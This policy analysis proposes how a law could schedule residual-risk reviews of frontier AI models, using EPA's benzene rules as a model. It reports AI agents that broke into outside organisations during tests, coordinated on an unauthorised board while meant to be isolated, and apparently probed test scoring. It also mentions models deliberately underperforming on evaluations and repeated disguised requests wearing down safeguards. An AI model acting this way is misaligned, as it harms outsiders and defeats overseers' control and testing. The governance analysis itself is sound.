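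As a rough statistical rule, if something hasn't happened in n years, its yearly chance is probably below 3/n, so observation alone would take 30,000 years to confirm a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with meltdowns, so they measure how often pumps and valves fail and combine the results. AI testers can do part of this by measuring how often a safeguard fails. For steps they can't measure, Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts for estimates tied to test results. The panel might decide, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it added 10 percentage points to a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company.

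Attackers also adapt. Suppose a safeguard lets through 20 in 1,000 disguised requests, as the second-best developer's does in the earlier example. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 different disguises would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98^100). In practice attempts are not independent, and one answer may be far from enough to build a weapon. But people share methods that work, so the failure rate can rise far above the one measured before release within days.

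The last difficulty is that a capable model may do worse on a test than it could, and may do so deliberately, whereas benzene is as toxic in a laboratory as it is beside a factory. Collman and colleagues point out that a test shows the least a model can do, since later users may find better ways to draw out its abilities, and they think companies often treat the result as the most it can do. A regulator could add a safety factor, as EPA does when it divides the dose of benzene that harmed workers by 300. But a factor for hidden ability would be largely a guess, while researchers know something about how much people differ in their sensitivity to benzene.

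These problems limit the role of an estimate but don't make it useless. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, recommends numerical estimates where modelling is possible and structured scenarios where the margin of error is too wide. A regulator could reasonably use a probability for some cyberattacks, because it has data on past attacks, and a scenario for loss of control, because it has almost no data.

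### Who would judge

Under section 112, EPA estimates the risk, decides how much is acceptable and writes the rule. An AI law could divide these jobs, because no single body has all the information. Developers know the most about their models, but governments know more about who might misuse them because they have classified intelligence. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds that the American government doesn't yet have the access, testing methods or staff to evaluate frontier models by itself, though it could acquire all three.

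Campos et al. and Koessler et al. agree that regulators should set the limit, since the public bears the risk and companies have no mandate to accept it on the public's behalf. The developer could then argue that its model's risk is below the limit, as nuclear operators do in Europe, and independent testers could check the inputs. The government would supply its own estimate of the number and skill of likely attackers. Khan thinks a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

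The regulator must also be able to act on the review's findings. Khan compares proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026. Under OpenAI's, a federal body would evaluate models before release but could not block them. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails evaluation. Only Anthropic's would be a residual-risk review in the section 112 sense, because OpenAI's includes no duty to add protection when the risk is unacceptable.

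### What "once" could mean

A factory that EPA reviews in year 8 will probably be making the same product with similar equipment in year 16, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times in two years. A law that requires a one-time review of frontier AI therefore has to specify what gets reviewed once.

The review could cover the whole industry once, after the first standards take effect. This would give Congress a useful picture of the risk at that date, but companies would soon retire most of the models reviewed.

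Companies release models so often that reviewing each one would be difficult, though it seems the more natural approach. Anthropic published its reports on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 only 24 days apart. Many new models are also less capable than one the company has already assessed, so a full review of each would waste effort. A model can also change after its review. The FRONTIER Act's category for such changes, "substantial modification", includes letting customers retrain a model or releasing its weights.

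If the law required one review for each capability level, the regulator could concentrate on the models most likely to bring new dangers. But risk can rise while capability stays the same, for example when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Companies may also disagree about whether a model has reached a level, as Anthropic found with its own.

The law could instead require a review for each deployment. The same model poses different risks when only a company's staff can use it, when anyone can pay to use it, and when anyone can download its weights. Releasing the weights deserves a separate review because nobody can recall them once they have been widely copied. But developers change their products often, and a review of every small change would be hard to justify.

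AIGI proposes that companies assess risk repeatedly, at defined points in a system's life. The most workable version seems to be a full review before each new capability level and before any large expansion of access, with an expiry date for each finding.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

The growth model from the earlier sections gives a way to choose that date. Suppose a review finds that the risk is 40 per cent of the ceiling and that risk doubles every year. The finding expires after t years, when:

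0.4 × 2^t = 1, so t = 1.32 years, or about 16 months

The table shows how the answer depends on both assumptions.

| Risk at the review, as a share of the ceiling | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every year | Doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 40% | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 80% | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |

If the risk doubled every year, it would have to start below 0.4 per cent of the ceiling for a finding to last eight years, the interval in section 112. As before, the growth rate is an assumption. An expiry date would still be useful, because a developer that wanted fewer reviews could get them by reducing the risk further below the ceiling.

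Anthropic's published ratings show that a finding can also go out of date much faster than steady growth would suggest. The company rates what it calls alignment risk, the risk from harmful actions that a model takes itself. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic excluded cases in which people deliberately use the model to do harm. A good rating therefore doesn't cover biological misuse and can't replace a finding on the total risk.

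On 30 June 2026, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Sonnet 5, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated it "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 5*). It gave this rating partly because Anthropic had already rated the risk as very low for a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, and Opus 5 showed no new worrying behaviour.

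In September, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed the rating to "low rather than very low". It said it had become less certain after recent disclosures, some of them its own, about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the company revealed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April.

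The July and September ratings covered different models, so they don't show that any one model became more dangerous. But Anthropic said it based the September rating on its own uncertainty, which presumably also applies to the models it rated in July. The evidence behind the July finding had weakened within about six weeks. No regular review schedule would have caught that, so a law also needs a way to reopen a finding.

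Another weakness of the ratings is that they have no published number attached. The risk rose from one model to the next while the label stayed at "very low", and an outsider can't tell how much more the risk could have risen before the label changed. An error in stating the rating can also mislead readers. In June Anthropic (2026) had to correct the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave the rating as "low" when the body of the report gave "very low".

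### Risk before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could break into computer systems. During the test, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

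OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

One incident gives little basis for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but it shows that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, with no customer involved. A review required only before public release would not have covered the test. Some models may never face such a review because they are never released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one model in Anthropic's August report that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company plans to use only internally.

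The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would rightly assess internal use as well as public release. The first review should come before a new model gets access to the internet or the developer's own systems, even for tests. Campos and colleagues show how a company can start even earlier. Before the final training run, it can model the risks, choose its thresholds and predict which safeguards it will need, leaving only the tests that require the finished model.

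### Two years under a combined schedule

Suppose a law sets a ceiling of 10 in 10,000 a year on the chance that all of a developer's models together contribute to a catastrophe. The figure is invented, and is ten times looser than the American limit for damage to a reactor core. The law has four parts:

- **Risk review:** The developer needs one before it first uses a model that it expects to reach a new capability level, and another before it gives many more people access.
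- **Technology review:** Every year, the regulator reconsiders the minimum safeguards for all companies.
- **Reopening:** The regulator must reconsider a finding after a serious incident, an attack that defeats several companies' safeguards, or a test result that contradicts the finding.
- **Emergency power:** The regulator can suspend a dangerous use for up to 14 days, and needs a court's approval to continue.

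Each finding expires when yearly doubling would bring the risk up to the ceiling. For an imaginary developer with one model in use and another in training, two years might go like this:

| Month | What happens | Estimated risk (in 10,000 a year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk review of Model A | 4 | Approved for 16 months |
| 7 | First technology review ends | No new estimate | Stricter minimum for new models from month 9 and for Model A from month 13 |
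| 10 | A new attack defeats several companies' safeguards, and the regulator reopens the finding | 13, then 5 after repairs | Limits on biology answers until the repairs work, then approval for 12 months |
| 15 | Risk review before the first use of Model B, at a new capability level | 16, or 8 with stronger safeguards | Internal use only, with the stronger safeguards, for just under 4 months |
| 18 | Risk review before Model B replaces Model A for the public | 5 | Approved for 12 months |
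| 19 | Second technology review ends | No new estimate | Stricter minimum for new models from month 21 and for Model B from month 25 |
| 21 | Agents running on Model B break into another company's computers during a test | Unknown | Emergency order stops unsupervised agents for 14 days |
| 22 | The regulator reopens the finding | 7, with agents kept offline | Approved for 6 months |

By month 10, nine months of growth had raised the risk from 4 to about 6.7, and the new attack that month doubled it. Without the power to reopen the finding, the regulator would have had to wait until the approval ran out in month 17.

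Month 15 shows why the technology review isn't enough. The developer's existing safeguards met the latest minimum, but with Model B they would have left the risk at 16, well above the ceiling. To pass the risk review, the developer had to do more than any rule on best practice required. Even then, the remaining risk was so close to the ceiling that the approval was for less than four months.

The technology review matters most if the estimates are wrong. If the true risk in month 1 was 12 rather than 4, the regulator approved a model that it should have stopped. The stricter minimum still made that model somewhat safer in month 13, even if no one had noticed the mistake.

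The emergency power in month 21 needs tight limits, because the regulator uses it before it knows what happened. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has several worth copying. An order can cover a single use of a model instead of the whole model, and must state the conditions for ending the order. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days, where the government must show adequate evidence. The government can't issue a second provisional order for the same conduct without materially different facts.

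### Cost, delay, false precision and discretion

This schedule would require five risk assessments in two years, counting the two reopened findings. At $20 million each, they would cost $100 million. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending test for a very large developer would spend about $6.7 billion on AI over the same period, so the reviews would add about 1.5 per cent to its AI spending.

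The objection is stronger for a smaller company. Khan calls audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for a start-up whose models are approaching the frontier. If the start-up spent $500 million over two years, the same reviews would cost 20 per cent of that. Exempting it would be a poor answer, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. A fund that all developers pay into according to their revenue would spread the cost and keep the review.

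Developers may worry more about delay than cost, since a rival could release its model first. OpenAI's blueprint addresses this by letting a developer go ahead if the evaluator misses a deadline. Khan objects that the evaluator's capacity limits how strong such a review can be, and EPA's record suggests that missed deadlines would be common. Making developers wait until the regulator finishes, however long that takes, would punish them for the agency's slowness.

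The law could make what happens when the regulator misses its deadline depend on the danger. If a model is no more capable than one the regulator has already approved, and the developer isn't widening access much, the developer could proceed. If the model reaches a new level of capability, the developer would have to wait for a decision, but the law would limit how many times the regulator could extend the deadline. This would delay some safe models, but a late approval costs a company some weeks of sales, while releasing an unsafe model could be impossible to undo.

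Critics can also fairly call a figure such as 4 in 10,000 false precision, because the inputs are so uncertain. Collman and colleagues answer that engineers should put a number on their uncertainty even when the number is a guess, because others can then see the reasoning and correct it. That is a good argument for publishing estimates but a weaker one for letting a single figure decide whether a company may release a product. Koessler and colleagues would use estimates to inform the decision, but would not let them settle it until they become more reliable.

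The regulator could do this by asking for a range. It would approve the model if the whole range is below the ceiling and refuse it if the whole range is above. When the ceiling falls inside the range, as it often would, the developer would have to add safeguards or produce better evidence, and officials would have to use judgement. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure the risks from loss of control or from AI that improves itself. Reviews of these dangers would have to start with scenarios, and publishing a probability for them would be misleading.

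One objection is that a review requiring this much judgement gives officials too much discretion. They may reopen a finding for political reasons, or decline to reopen it because a company has persuaded them. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which is usually the developer. EPA now makes a similar complaint about its second review of ethylene oxide.

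Congress could remove part of the problem by listing and defining the triggers in the statute. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government had still not settled which incidents count as critical. It would help with the rest if the regulator had to take public comment and give written reasons, and if a developer or a member of the public could ask a court to check whether it had followed the evidence. Officials would still have some discretion, but the alternative is to leave the same judgements to developers, who now give fewer reasons for them and face no court review.
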